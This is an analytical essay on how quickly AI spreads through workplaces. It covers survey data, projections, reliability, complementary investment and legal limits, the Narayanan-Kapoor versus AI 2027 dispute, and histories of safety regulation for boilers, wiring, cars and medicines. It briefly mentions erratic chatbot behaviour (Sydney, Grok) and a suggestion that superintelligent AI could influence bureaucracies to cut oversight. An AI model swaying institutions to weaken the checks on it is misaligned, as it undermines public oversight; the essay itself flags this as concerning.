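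The survey can also miss some AI use, because it covers only ten tasks per occupation and people may not notice AI built into other software. Bick and colleagues therefore treat their rates as a lower bound. The logs at least record what people did. This evidence makes it fairly safe to say that people use language models for much less than the models could help with, but it doesn't establish the size of that gap well enough to base a forecast on it.

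### Europe and poorer countries

The 69% in Yotzov and colleagues' survey is an average over four countries. The US rate was 78%, so if the countries count equally, the average for Britain, Germany and Australia is about 66%. Firms there use AI nearly as widely as American firms do. American executives were more optimistic, though, expecting AI to raise productivity by 2.25% over three years, compared with the four-country average of 1.4%.

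Worldwide figures mostly describe large organisations. Benaich cites a mid-2026 McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. More than a third of the respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, and McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's share of world GDP, so firms in poor countries hardly affect the total.

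In Anthropic's survey, respondents in high-income countries put the share of their tasks that AI can do about ten percentage points lower than respondents elsewhere did. The company had earlier found that people in lower-income economies hand Claude more of a task at once, even after adjusting for the kinds of task they bring. Both findings cover only people who already use Claude, so they don't show how many people in those countries use AI at all. Only a count of users and hours would show whether AI is repeating the pattern that Comin and Mestieri found, of faster arrival but shallower use.

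### Extending the Census curve

Since the Census Bureau publishes a new rate every two weeks, it is tempting to extend the line. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the quantity ln(s/(1 − s)), where s is the share of firms using AI, rises by the same amount every year. The two ends of the consistent run give:

- mid-November 2025: ln(0.173/0.827) = −1.56
- early October 2026: ln(0.246/0.754) = −1.12

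That is a rise of 0.44 in 0.88 years, or about 0.50 a year. The quantity is zero at 50%, which is 1.12 away, so the curve reaches 50% in 1.12/0.50 = 2.2 years, around the end of 2028. The quantity is 2.20 at 90%, which is 3.32 away, so the curve reaches 90% in 6.6 years, in the spring of 2033.

Those dates depend heavily on the choice of data points. The U.S. Census Bureau's figure of 19.8% for early May lies below the curve. A curve through the November and May figures reaches half of firms in 2030 and 90% in 2036, while one through the May and October figures reaches those levels in mid-2028 and late 2031.

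The ceiling is also a guess. If it is set at 75%, the share of executives who expected their firm to be using AI within three years, the projection from the original two points reaches half of firms in spring 2029 and never reaches 90%. Firms' own predictions have recently been more accurate than this kind of projection, but they look only six months ahead. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI six months later, and just over 21% were, according to TechInformed's report on a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis.

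The national rate also counts every firm equally, and about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, so it mostly reflects very small businesses. Adoption among firms with 250 or more employees rose from about 30% at the start of 2026 to 40.7% in October, according to Willison's averages. By the same calculation, it would pass 50% in the spring of 2027. These firms employ more than half of the workforce.

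Finally, the adoption measure counts any use, so even 90% in 2033 would be weak evidence of deep use. The share of work hours is a better measure of depth, but projections from it vary widely. It rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in about a year and a half. A straight line through those figures reaches half of all work hours in the mid-2050s, while a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% reaches it in about 2035. With the share at only about 6%, it is too early to tell which projection is closer.

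## What delays adoption, and could capable AI remove the delays?

According to Narayanan's keynote, people who deploy AI name reliability as their main worry more often than anything else. Adoption is also delayed because firms have to reorganise before they benefit from AI, and because much of what a job requires isn't written down. The law restricts some uses, and some steps in a process take just as long even when the others speed up. People who expect diffusion to take decades and people who expect it to take years disagree mainly about how many of these delays more capable AI could remove on its own.

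### Unreliable performance on rare cases

An AI agent that scores 70% on a test of office tasks might complete the same 70% of tasks correctly every time, or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task. Narayanan reported in the keynote, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that none of the agent benchmarks his group examined distinguishes between these two cases.

This difference can determine whether AI saves a firm time. Suppose each task takes a person an hour. With the predictable agent, people do only the 30 tasks it can't, which averages 18 minutes per task. With the unpredictable one, people have to check everything and redo the failures. If a check takes 10 minutes, the average is 28 minutes, still a large saving. If a check takes 45 minutes, as it might for a long contract, the average is 63 minutes and the firm would do better without AI.

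Narayanan's group measured reliability with 10 to 12 metrics in four areas: consistency, robustness to small changes in the environment, whether an agent can tell if it has succeeded, and whether people can recover from its failures. Across models that three leading companies released over about two years, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The results come from two benchmarks, so they may not hold for every kind of work.

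Testing before release can also miss serious faults that appear only in use, as happened with Epic's sepsis tool and the early Bing chatbot Sydney. Sydney behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a handful of turns. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that caution about such failures has kept whole fields using old methods. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques, and none used transformers.

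### Investment that comes before the gains

*Complementary investment* is the retraining, reorganisation, data and equipment a firm needs before a new technology pays off. In the electrified factories, it was the new building layout. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) worked out how this spending affects productivity statistics. Accountants record a new computer as an asset, but they usually don't record the months staff spend learning to work differently because of it.

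A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, each producing $100,000 a year. For two years, it moves ten of them off their normal work to write down procedures, clean up data and train colleagues to use AI.

| Period | Workers on normal work | Workers reorganising | Measured output | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | $10.0 million | $100,000 |
| Years 1 and 2 | 90 | 10 | $9.0 million | $90,000 |
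| Year 3 onwards | 100 | 0 | $10.5 million | $105,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in the first year, although the workers are as productive as before. They are making $9 million of ordinary goods and $1 million of procedures and skills, which nobody counts. In year 3, measured productivity rises by 17%. This overstates the improvement, because the additional $500,000 a year is the return on an uncounted $2 million asset. A graph of measured productivity dips and then climbs past its starting point, roughly like a J.

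For a whole economy, the error in one year's productivity growth is:

true growth − measured growth = (m − 1) × (I/Y) × (g_I − g_K)

Here I/Y is measured investment in the technology as a share of output, and m is the full value of each dollar of that investment, including the uncounted work that goes with it. The last bracket is the growth rate of investment minus the growth rate of the accumulated capital. If m is 4, investment is 2% of output, and investment is growing at 30% a year while the capital grows at 10%, official figures understate productivity growth by 3 × 0.02 × 0.20, or 1.2 percentage points. Once investment grows more slowly than the capital, the figures overstate productivity growth.

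The economists estimate m from share prices, reasoning that investors value what accountants leave out. They cite a 2002 study in which each dollar of computer capital was associated with as much as $11.80 of market value. The standard error was about $4, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $4 to $20. Share prices also reflect market power and optimism, so they are an uncertain measure of reorganisation.

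In a later version of their abstract, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that US productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Their 2021 article attributes the 15.9% gap to uncounted investment related to computer hardware and software. The gap was therefore still widening several decades after offices began buying computers. They found small but growing effects for AI.

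The J-curve explains why a useful technology can look useless for years, but it isn't evidence that a particular technology is useful. In years 1 and 2, the hypothetical firm's accounts would look the same if the ten workers were wasting their time. Most executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey had seen no effect of AI on sales per employee, which is consistent with either an early J-curve or AI that doesn't yet do much for their firms.

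### Knowledge that nobody has written down

A new employee at a hospital or an insurer spends months learning how things are done there, mostly by watching and asking. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model can't learn this from documents, because it isn't written down. Developers have to acquire it industry by industry, and for complex tasks perhaps one organisation at a time. Privacy slows this further, since a hospital may be unwilling or legally unable to share its records with an AI company.

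In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), the AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel describes a dinner conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said that her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thought this missed the point, because her laboratory prepares slides in its own way and next week she will have another small task specific to that laboratory. Building a training process for each task wouldn't be worthwhile. People are valuable at work partly because they can learn such tasks from a brief explanation.

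### Legal limits and fear of liability

Some uses of AI are illegal however good the model is. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) mentions bans on legal advice from AI. Other uses need approval first, as medical devices do in the United States, or must meet the strict requirements that the European Union's AI Act sets for high-risk systems. Narayanan and Kapoor support regulating high-stakes uses but consider it a credible worry that existing rules are heavy enough to produce "runaway bureaucracy".

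Even where the law permits a use of AI, managers may hold back because their organisation would be held responsible for its mistakes. A doctor who follows bad advice from a chatbot faces the same malpractice claim as one who made the error alone. If an AI agent fails unpredictably, a firm also can't predict the legal costs of using it.

Legal delays vary widely in length. Alexander puts the regulatory delay for Waymo, the driverless taxi company, at only about five years. Narayanan and Kapoor note that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the costs of not modernising it are enormous and well known.

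### Steps that stay slow

Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering the result, which includes testing, maintenance and understanding the code well enough to be accountable for it. He estimates that the coding was only about a third of the work to begin with. If AI speeds up a share p of a job by a factor of k, and everything else takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by:

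1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If coding takes up one third of the job (p = 1/3), coding ten times faster makes the whole job 1.43 times faster. Even instant coding would make it only 1.5 times faster. Narayanan thinks deciding and delivering may even be growing as coding shrinks.

Drug development is a more extreme case. Clinical trials often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years, so most of the wait would remain even if a model designed a perfect drug tomorrow. In their newsletter post *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI repeatedly speeds up steps that were not causing the delay. Earlier software had already made those steps fast, and the steps that remain slow are often limited by regulation or some other outside constraint. They add that in law and scientific research, competition can absorb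 the gain. For example, a lawsuit may not end any sooner if both sides can write twice as many documents.

### The case for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these causes together put AI's main economic effects decades away, even if methods improve arbitrarily fast. Developers learn what a product gets wrong mostly from its use, and people extend its use only as it improves. Each round of use and improvement takes time. Self-driving cars have been going through these rounds for more than two decades, because each stage of road testing had to be safe enough to justify a slightly larger one. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours, because it could play against itself and losing a game harms nobody. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most consequential work to resemble driving.

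They also expect the tasks that make up knowledge work to change. Once AI can do a task cheaply, the task loses much of its economic value, and people shift to work AI can't yet do. If so, "half of knowledge work" will mean half of a different set of tasks in 2040 than it does now.

However, one of their own examples suggests that some of what looks like human slowness is due to inconvenient products, which a company can fix in one release. Nearly a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose automatically when to think, and use rose dramatically without users needing to learn anything.

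### The reply from the authors of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and then improves extremely fast. Alexander co-wrote it, and he wrote the group's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. That reply, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, makes three main points about diffusion.

The first is that people adopt a general assistant without asking their institution. A hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor in the 2010s had to hold meetings, pay a vendor millions of dollars and train its staff. A doctor who wants a second opinion from ChatGPT types in the treatment plan. The reply cites a study from about 2024 in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making, and Alexander, who is a doctor, finds the figure believable. On this view, the slow uptake of the old statistical tools on Narayanan and Kapoor's list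 shows only that people adopted general AI instead.

In response, Narayanan and Kapoor's guide cites an American Medical Association survey. Most doctors did use AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes, and only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. "Clinical decision-making" can mean much more than a second opinion, so the two surveys may not conflict, and both are too old to show what doctors do now. Doctors can consult AI without permission, but they can't let it sign prescriptions. AI assistance can therefore spread very quickly through unofficial use without bringing AI much closer to doing half of the work itself.

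Alexander and his colleagues also think that the boldest adopters determine how fast AI spreads, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious. Alexander's group cites Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update in 2025. Millions of people went on asking it factual questions after the company briefly took it down. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the dispute, suggests that boldness might spread through start-ups that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, and take business from firms that obey them. How well this works depends on the industry. An AI-run marketing agency can undercut its rivals from the day it opens, but an AI-run clinic first needs a licence, which boldness doesn't help it get.

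The third point is that AI may come to need less experience to learn a task. Some teenagers can drive passably after 10 or 20 hours at the wheel. If AI needed two decades, the AI Futures Project argues, that is because it learns less from each example than people do, and this could improve. An AI that learned as efficiently as a teenager would not need a long series of ever larger road tests to learn to drive.

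An AI system that learned to drive quickly might still need many test cases to prove that it was safe. If a system handles n independent cases without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing with that confidence that it fails less than once in a million cases therefore takes about three million cases without a failure. Examiners can license a teenager after a short test because they already know a lot about how human drivers behave. They would have to learn as much about a new kind of driver, and possibly again after each major update. A large fleet could collect the evidence in months rather than decades, but only if regulators allow it on the road before the evidence is complete.

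### AI that learns on the job

Patel takes the argument about learning further and calls talk of slow diffusion "cope" for abilities that the models lack. Six months earlier, in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he had written that the largest American companies were holding back on language models because it was hard to get normal, humanlike labour out of them, not because their managers were stodgy.

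Patel argues that if AI could learn on the job as people do, it would join a firm more easily than a new employee. It could read all of the company's messages and files in minutes and pick up what other copies had learned. Hiring people is risky because it is hard to tell in advance who is good, but a firm could copy a model it had already vetted. Patel quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher, who says human-level AI could join the economy right away by doing the same things that skilled and enterprising immigrants do.

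This is a good explanation of much of the delay so far. It fits Epoch AI's finding that none of six leading models met the standard for an employee, and it weakens the comparison with electricity. Early electric motors gave little benefit in factories built for steam, but offices already suit human workers, so an AI that worked like a person could fill an existing job without any redesign.

However, a nurse or an accountant arrives with a licence and can be sued, disciplined or struck off, and firms know roughly what mistakes to expect from people. An AI with the same skills would have none of this until someone changed the law or built up a record of its performance. The same difficulty arises in Byrnes's comparison with immigrants, since many immigrant doctors have to requalify before they can practise.

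Patel also expected the missing ability to arrive in stages. In December 2025, he thought AI companies would soon release something they called continual learning, but that reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years. In that case, AI would gradually become easier to employ, and firms would have some time to adjust.

### What the two sides agreed on

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay with three *AI 2027* authors in *Asterisk*, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who had brought them together, wrote the first draft. The essay defines *strong AGI* (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can learn, adapt, act on its own and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and so can do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply.

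All of them expected diffusion to stay fairly gradual until strong AGI exists, as industries hand over tasks once they are convinced that AI is reliable enough. All of them also agreed that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the decade, nothing about the result will be normal. The dispute is therefore about how soon such a system could be developed, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that it would spread slowly. They think nobody can build one in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from long use in the real world, which would slow its development. They expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

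The essay's predictions for the next few years can already be compared with events:

- **Benchmarks.** The authors thought it possible that AI would match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, perhaps even on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar games. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test.
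- **Science.** They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. This has already failed, at least in theoretical computer science. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of an algorithm that most experts had thought impossible, with no human input.
- **Everyday tasks.** None of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They meant reliability like a travel agent's, who might choose an inconvenient flight but would not send a customer to London.
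- **Strong AGI.** They thought it would probably not arrive before 2029. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

The *AI 2027* side has since moved its dates forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. It is a lower bar than strong AGI, because an AI could be superb at AI research and still be a poor nurse or negotiator. But if they are right, the period in which both sides expect gradual diffusion may be short.

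On the same day, Kapoor and colleagues repeated their claim that the speed of human and organisational change would limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities would. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research and write it up, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. This is compatible with the success in theoretical computer science, because a computer can check a mathematical proof. Open-ended tasks matter more for diffusion, because most office work has no answer that a computer can check.

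### Which delays better AI would shorten

More capable AI should help most with complementary investment, because much of it is knowledge work that a capable enough AI could do. Managers would still have to agree on who does what afterwards. Unwritten knowledge should also become less of an obstacle if AI can learn it from a few examples and firms let it observe the work. Reliability has improved slowly so far, but research can raise it because it is a property of the AI systems. Proving that a system is reliable takes longer because, by the 3/n rule, showing a lower failure rate requires proportionally more trials without a failure.

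Other delays depend little on intelligence. It takes five years to learn whether a treatment keeps patients well for five years. Concrete has to set, and factories have to wait for the machines they order. The AI Futures Project accepts that industrial uses face more barriers, especially where they require robots and refitted factories, though it doesn't think these are insurmountable. A legislature could get a flawless draft bill from an AI in an afternoon and still spend three years debating it, because legislators disagree about whose interests should prevail.

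People can still shorten some of these delays by changing the rules. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether simulated testing could replace part of a drug trial, and how to redesign the agencies that oversee trials. Better AI would make such reforms more attractive, but people would still have to enact them. The AI Futures Project suggests that AI companies with superintelligent systems could use them to influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. This is concerning because it would remove a delay by weakening the institutions that impose it.

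The physical delays that are hardest to remove matter little for Alexander's diffusion gap, which covers only knowledge work. AI could do a claims adjuster's job without any new construction, for example. It could therefore be doing half of all knowledge work within a few years of becoming capable of it, even if new drugs and rebuilt factories took decades. Legal limits are the main delay that still matters for knowledge work, since they apply directly to lawyers, doctors, accountants and many others.

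### Estimates of the diffusion gap

Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, reaches a similar view of the causes. He gives a 25% chance that the gap will last less than 3 years and a 50% chance that it will last less than 10. He attributes almost all of the chance of a longer gap to regulation. He declines to give a 75% estimate because he thinks other changes would have made the idea of diffusion obsolete by then.

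His median starts from the personal computer, which he says took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most of them. He then halves this on the grounds that early AI has spread faster than the PC in nearly every way, including the growth of company revenue. The halving is the weakest step, because in Bick and colleagues' surveys generative AI had spread at work only about as fast as the PC, and possibly less deeply. Without the halving, the same reasoning would give 20 years. But the comparison uses today's AI, and the gap begins only when a far more capable system exists, which could do much of the installation itself.

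Other estimates are less specific. Narayanan expects the barriers to fall gradually over "a couple of decades". Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, describes the world as less than five years into a revolution that could take a century. Narayanan counts from now, when AI can't yet do most jobs, and Lambert describes a change in everyday life, so neither figure measures Alexander's gap. Of the three estimates, only Alexander's sets a start, an end and a probability, so events could clearly count against it alone.

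Alexander also estimates how long AI will take, once the diffusion gap has begun, to clearly surpass the most brilliant people in nine fields out of ten. His median is 4 years, compared with 10 for the diffusion gap. In most of the futures he considers, AI will therefore be far more capable by the end of its spread through offices than it was at the start. Electric motors also improved while factories were adopting them, but AI, unlike motors, could help redesign the workplaces that adopt it.

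## How long did safety rules for earlier technologies take to build?

After a technology comes into wide use, there is often a second delay before it becomes reasonably safe. The delay ends when there are detailed rules, people who enforce them, and preferably some evidence of less harm. In the United States it lasted about 60 years for factory boilers and about 50 for cars and medicines. Electric wiring had a national code after 15 years, when few buildings yet had electricity. The start and end dates are matters of judgement, and choosing different ones could change each figure by ten years or more.

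### Steam boilers

Eighteenth-century boilers seldom worked at more than 10 pounds per square inch, and they rarely burst. In the early 1800s, engineers began using pressures above 30 pounds because this made engines cheaper to run. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* lists 2 recorded explosions of boilers on land in Britain in the first decade of the century, 104 in the 1840s and 483 in the 1860s, when they killed 710 people. Better records explain part of the increase, but from about 1840 deaths also grew faster than the horsepower in use. Some operators put bricks on the safety valve to raise the pressure. One factory inspector knew of a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers.

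Steam users and insurers acted before the government did. According to Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a group in Manchester founded an association to inspect boilers after a disastrous explosion in 1854. A company founded in 1859 combined inspection with insurance, and the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the idea to the United States in 1866. Inspection used up about half of the premiums but prevented enough claims to pay for itself. In the ten years to 1915, inspectors found nearly 1.7 million defects, more than a tenth of them dangerous.

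Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* records that the Hartford company wrote construction standards in 1888 and boiler manufacturers adopted them a year later. State laws came after a boiler explosion in March 1905 levelled a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1909 and Ohio followed in 1911, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. That year the society set up a committee of engineers, professors, manufacturers and an insurance engineer to write a national code, which it published in 1915. State rules still differed so much that one boiler carried 22 separate stamps of approval.

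In 1880, 170 boiler explosions killed 259 people in the United States, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. In the ten years to about 2001, accidents with boilers and other pressure vessels killed just under 13 people a year in North America, according to ACHR News' *Boiler Accident Reports*. Annual deaths fell by about 95%, but only partly because of the boiler code. Electric motors also replaced steam engines in factories, which left far fewer people working next to boilers.

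Steamboats provide better evidence, because researchers can compare explosions with the distance people travelled. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) makes this comparison for boats on the Mississippi and the other western rivers between 1825 and 1860. Congress passed the first federal safety regulation in 1838, after an explosion near Cincinnati killed 151 people. The law required inspections twice a year but gave inspectors no criteria, and the paper finds that it had no effect. A second law, in 1852, required inspectors to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. It also let them license engineers and required a safety valve in a locked case.

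The average rate of explosions per person-mile had already fallen by 82% between 1825–29 and 1848–52, mainly through many small improvements in machinery and practice. It then fell by another 72% in 1853–60. Langlois and colleagues extended the earlier trend to estimate the rates without the 1852 law, and the actual rates averaged 63% below that projection. The gap shrank from 77% in 1853 to 42% in 1860, so the law may partly have brought forward improvements that were coming anyway.

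### Electric wiring

By 1881, one insurer had reported 23 fires in 65 New England textile mills with electric light, according to *NEC History*. In 1882, the year Edison's Pearl Street Station opened, the National Board of Fire Underwriters adopted wiring rules that New York insurers had written, according to Mike Holt Enterprises' *NEC History and Purpose*.

William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer, inspected the untried electrical installations at the Chicago World's Fair in 1893. He then opened a testing laboratory with $350 of equipment and signed its first report in March 1894, according to Brady's *129 Years*. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories, whose tests of electrical products helped insurers judge what was safe to install.

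By 1895, the United States had five conflicting wiring codes. Electrical and insurance groups met in New York in March 1896 to agree on a single code. The organisers sent a draft to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe for comment, according to Electrical Contractor's *125 and Counting*. The fire insurers issued the first National Electrical Code in 1897.

Few factories or homes used electricity then. By 1919, electricity drove about half of factory machinery. The committee finished the code's 13th edition the next year, according to NEMA's *The 1920 National Electrical Code* (2019). Most American buildings therefore got electricity after the code existed.

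One likely reason for this speed is that the mills already had fire insurance. Insurers paid for electrical fires from the start, and they already employed inspectors. It is unclear how many fires the code prevented. Measuring that would require counts of both electrical fires and wired buildings, and the 1881 figure comes from a single insurer.

### Cars

Registered motor vehicles in the United States rose from under half a million in 1910 to 9.2 million in 1920, and annual road deaths rose from 1,599 to 12,155, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026). The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* dates the first estimate of the miles Americans drove to 1923. Mileage estimates made it possible to separate changes in the safety of driving from changes in how much people drove.

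Congress did not authorise national safety standards for new cars until 1966. Road deaths had risen by 40% in five years, and in 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader had blamed dangerous car design in his book *Unsafe at Any Speed*.

In the highway agency's figures, deaths per 100 million miles fell from 21.02 in 1923 to 5.50 in 1966, a drop of 74% in 43 years. They then fell to 1.19 by 2024, a drop of 78% in 58 years. The average annual percentage decline was slightly larger before the federal law than after it.

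The rate fell by only 4% in the nine years before the 1966 law, but by 38% in the nine years after. Some of the later drop came from the fuel shortage and the national speed limit of 55 miles per hour, since the rate fell by 14% in 1974 alone. The national figures also don't separate the effects of safer cars from those of better roads, emergency medicine and driving habits. But improvement had nearly stopped before 1966, so the law plausibly helped restart it.

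Total US road deaths fell much less than the death rate per mile, from 50,894 in 1966 to 39,254 in 2024, because Americans drove more than three and a half times as far in 2024. Growth in a technology's use can cancel most of the benefit of making each use much safer.

### Medicines

Americans had been buying mass-marketed remedies for decades when Congress passed the Pure Food and Drugs Act in 1906. According to Agres, in *100 Years*, the act banned adulterated and misbranded medicines from interstate trade, and a 1912 amendment prohibited false claims of a cure on labels. Neither law required companies to test drugs before selling them.

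In 1937, a liquid medicine containing diethylene glycol, a poison, killed 107 people. The manufacturer had broken the law only by calling it an "elixir", a name reserved for drugs containing ethanol, as The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* explains. In 1938, Congress required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it. Applications were approved automatically if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not respond in time, according to the FDA's *Promoting Safe and Effective Drugs for 100 Years*.

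The next major change came in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects abroad. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept it off the American market. News reports about this built support for a law that required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The disaster helped pass a reform that dealt largely with another problem, since proof that thalidomide worked would not have made it safer.

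The harm these laws prevented is hard to measure. The 107 deaths from the elixir were easy to count, but the death of a patient who took a useless drug instead of an effective one would probably be recorded only as a death from the disease.

| Technology in the US | Wide use to working rules | Who did most of the work | Main trigger | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 1820s to 1852, about 30 years | Boat builders, researchers, Congress | Repeated explosions | Explosions per person-mile down about 95% from 1825–29 to 1853–60 |
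| Factory boilers | 1850s to 1915, about 60 years | Insurers and engineers | Brockton explosion, 1905 | Deaths down from 259 in 1880 to about 13 a year by the 1990s |
| Electric wiring | 1882 to 1897, about 15 years | Fire insurers and engineers | Fires in mills | Unclear |
| Cars | 1910s to 1966, about 50 years | Statisticians and legislators | Rising deaths in the 1960s | Deaths per mile down 74% from 1923 to 1966, then 78% by 2024 |
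| Medicines | Before 1906 to 1962, over 50 years | Legislators and FDA officials | Elixir deaths, 1937; thalidomide, 1962 | No overall measure |

### What the rules depended on

Much of the knowledge needed for safety rules came from accidents. Marten's *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872), an engineer's register, lists 1,046 explosions and 4,076 deaths. People could compile a list like this, or calculate driving deaths per mile, only after the technology was in use.

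Some of the knowledge behind safety rules came from experiments. After an explosion near Memphis killed about 60 people in 1830, the federal government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study boilers, probably its first grant for scientific research. The institute's team ran experiments between 1831 and 1836, which included blowing up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that water inside a hot boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and then exploded. The experiments required no further deaths, but the team knew what to study because of earlier accidents in use.

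For wiring and factory boilers, private standards also came before most of the laws. Massachusetts and Ohio passed boiler laws before the engineers had finished their national code, but the Hartford company's standards were already about twenty years old. The steamboat law of 1838 came before there were agreed standards, so its inspectors had no agreed test to apply. Medicines were different, because Congress demanded evidence of safety and left officials and companies to work out much of what would count.

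All of these rules soon needed more work. ASME says its boiler code grew from 114 small pages in 1915 to more than 16,000 larger ones in 2001. In 1966, the FDA commissioned a review of 4,000 drugs it had approved on safety alone, according to an FDA chronology. Safety can also get worse again. Road deaths per 100 million miles rose from 1.08 in 2014 to 1.38 in 2021 before starting to fall.

### Would earlier work have made people safer sooner?

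Most steamboat explosions happened at or near a dock. The pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main shaft, so they stopped when the boat did. Crews kept the fires burning during stops to save time, and as the water level fell, the fire could overheat and weaken the exposed metal. In 1832, Congress considered a bill to ban building up steam at a stop without enough water. The bill failed, and Congress did not require an adequate water supply until 1852.

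Langlois and colleagues' figures imply that boiler explosions killed about 2,300 people on the western rivers between 1833 and 1852. An earlier law would have saved only some of them, because low water in the boiler was not the only cause and pumps that could run while a boat was docked became common only shortly before 1852. But a legal requirement can encourage people to develop the equipment it calls for. Inventors obtained about 30 patents for steam gauges in the 1850s, when the new law required gauges, and almost none before.

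Some useful work would have cost very little, such as distributing the Franklin Institute's report more widely. The Institute printed only 500 separate copies, and few people on the rivers knew of the report. The Commissioner of Patents included long extracts in an 1849 report with a print run of 10,000, but by then the experiments were more than ten years old.

Britain lost evidence about boiler explosions because, until the 1880s, the only official investigation of an explosion on land was a coroner's inquest, held only if someone had died. Bartrip describes juries that knew nothing about boilers and almost always ruled deaths accidental. Coroners could call an engineer, but it was unclear who should pay, and two government departments each argued that boilers were the other's responsibility. In 1869, jurors in Oxford asked for a scientific investigation, and the coroner replied that he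 had no authority to pay for one. With a small budget and a clear decision about who was responsible, Britain could have collected decades of better evidence.

Early effort therefore seems to have been most useful when it went into experiments, accident records and ways to share both. Detailed laws were more likely to fail if they were passed before anyone knew what inspectors should check. Incentives also mattered. Insurers lost money when a boiler exploded or a mill burned down, whereas carmakers paid for few crashes before courts expanded product liability.

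### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why it is hard to choose when to regulate a technology. At first, nobody knows its effects well enough to say what needs changing, so "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time the effects are clear, people have organised their lives and businesses around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Change is also politically difficult by then, because groups that benefit from the technology resist controls (*Social Control of Technological Risks*).

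The four histories support the first half better than the second. Early boiler owners didn't know why boilers exploded. But Congress was still able to make steamboats safer in 1852, when they carried more than three times as many person-miles as in 1838. Many western boat owners even wanted a stronger inspection system, partly because the government would then pay for it.

By 1966, Americans had 94 million registered vehicles and had built much of the country around driving. Congress could require safer cars, but it could hardly have asked people to stop depending on them. Collingridge's dilemma therefore seems more serious for decisions about whether and where to use a technology than for decisions about how to build it. Collingridge advised favouring technologies that remain easy to correct, since nobody can predict every harm in advance.

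Electric wiring suggests that there can be a useful period for writing safety rules, after a technology's first accidents but before its widespread adoption. By the 1890s there had been enough electrical fires to learn from, but so few buildings were wired that a new code could still shape most later wiring. AI may be at a similar stage, since many people have tried it but few organisations have rebuilt their work around it.

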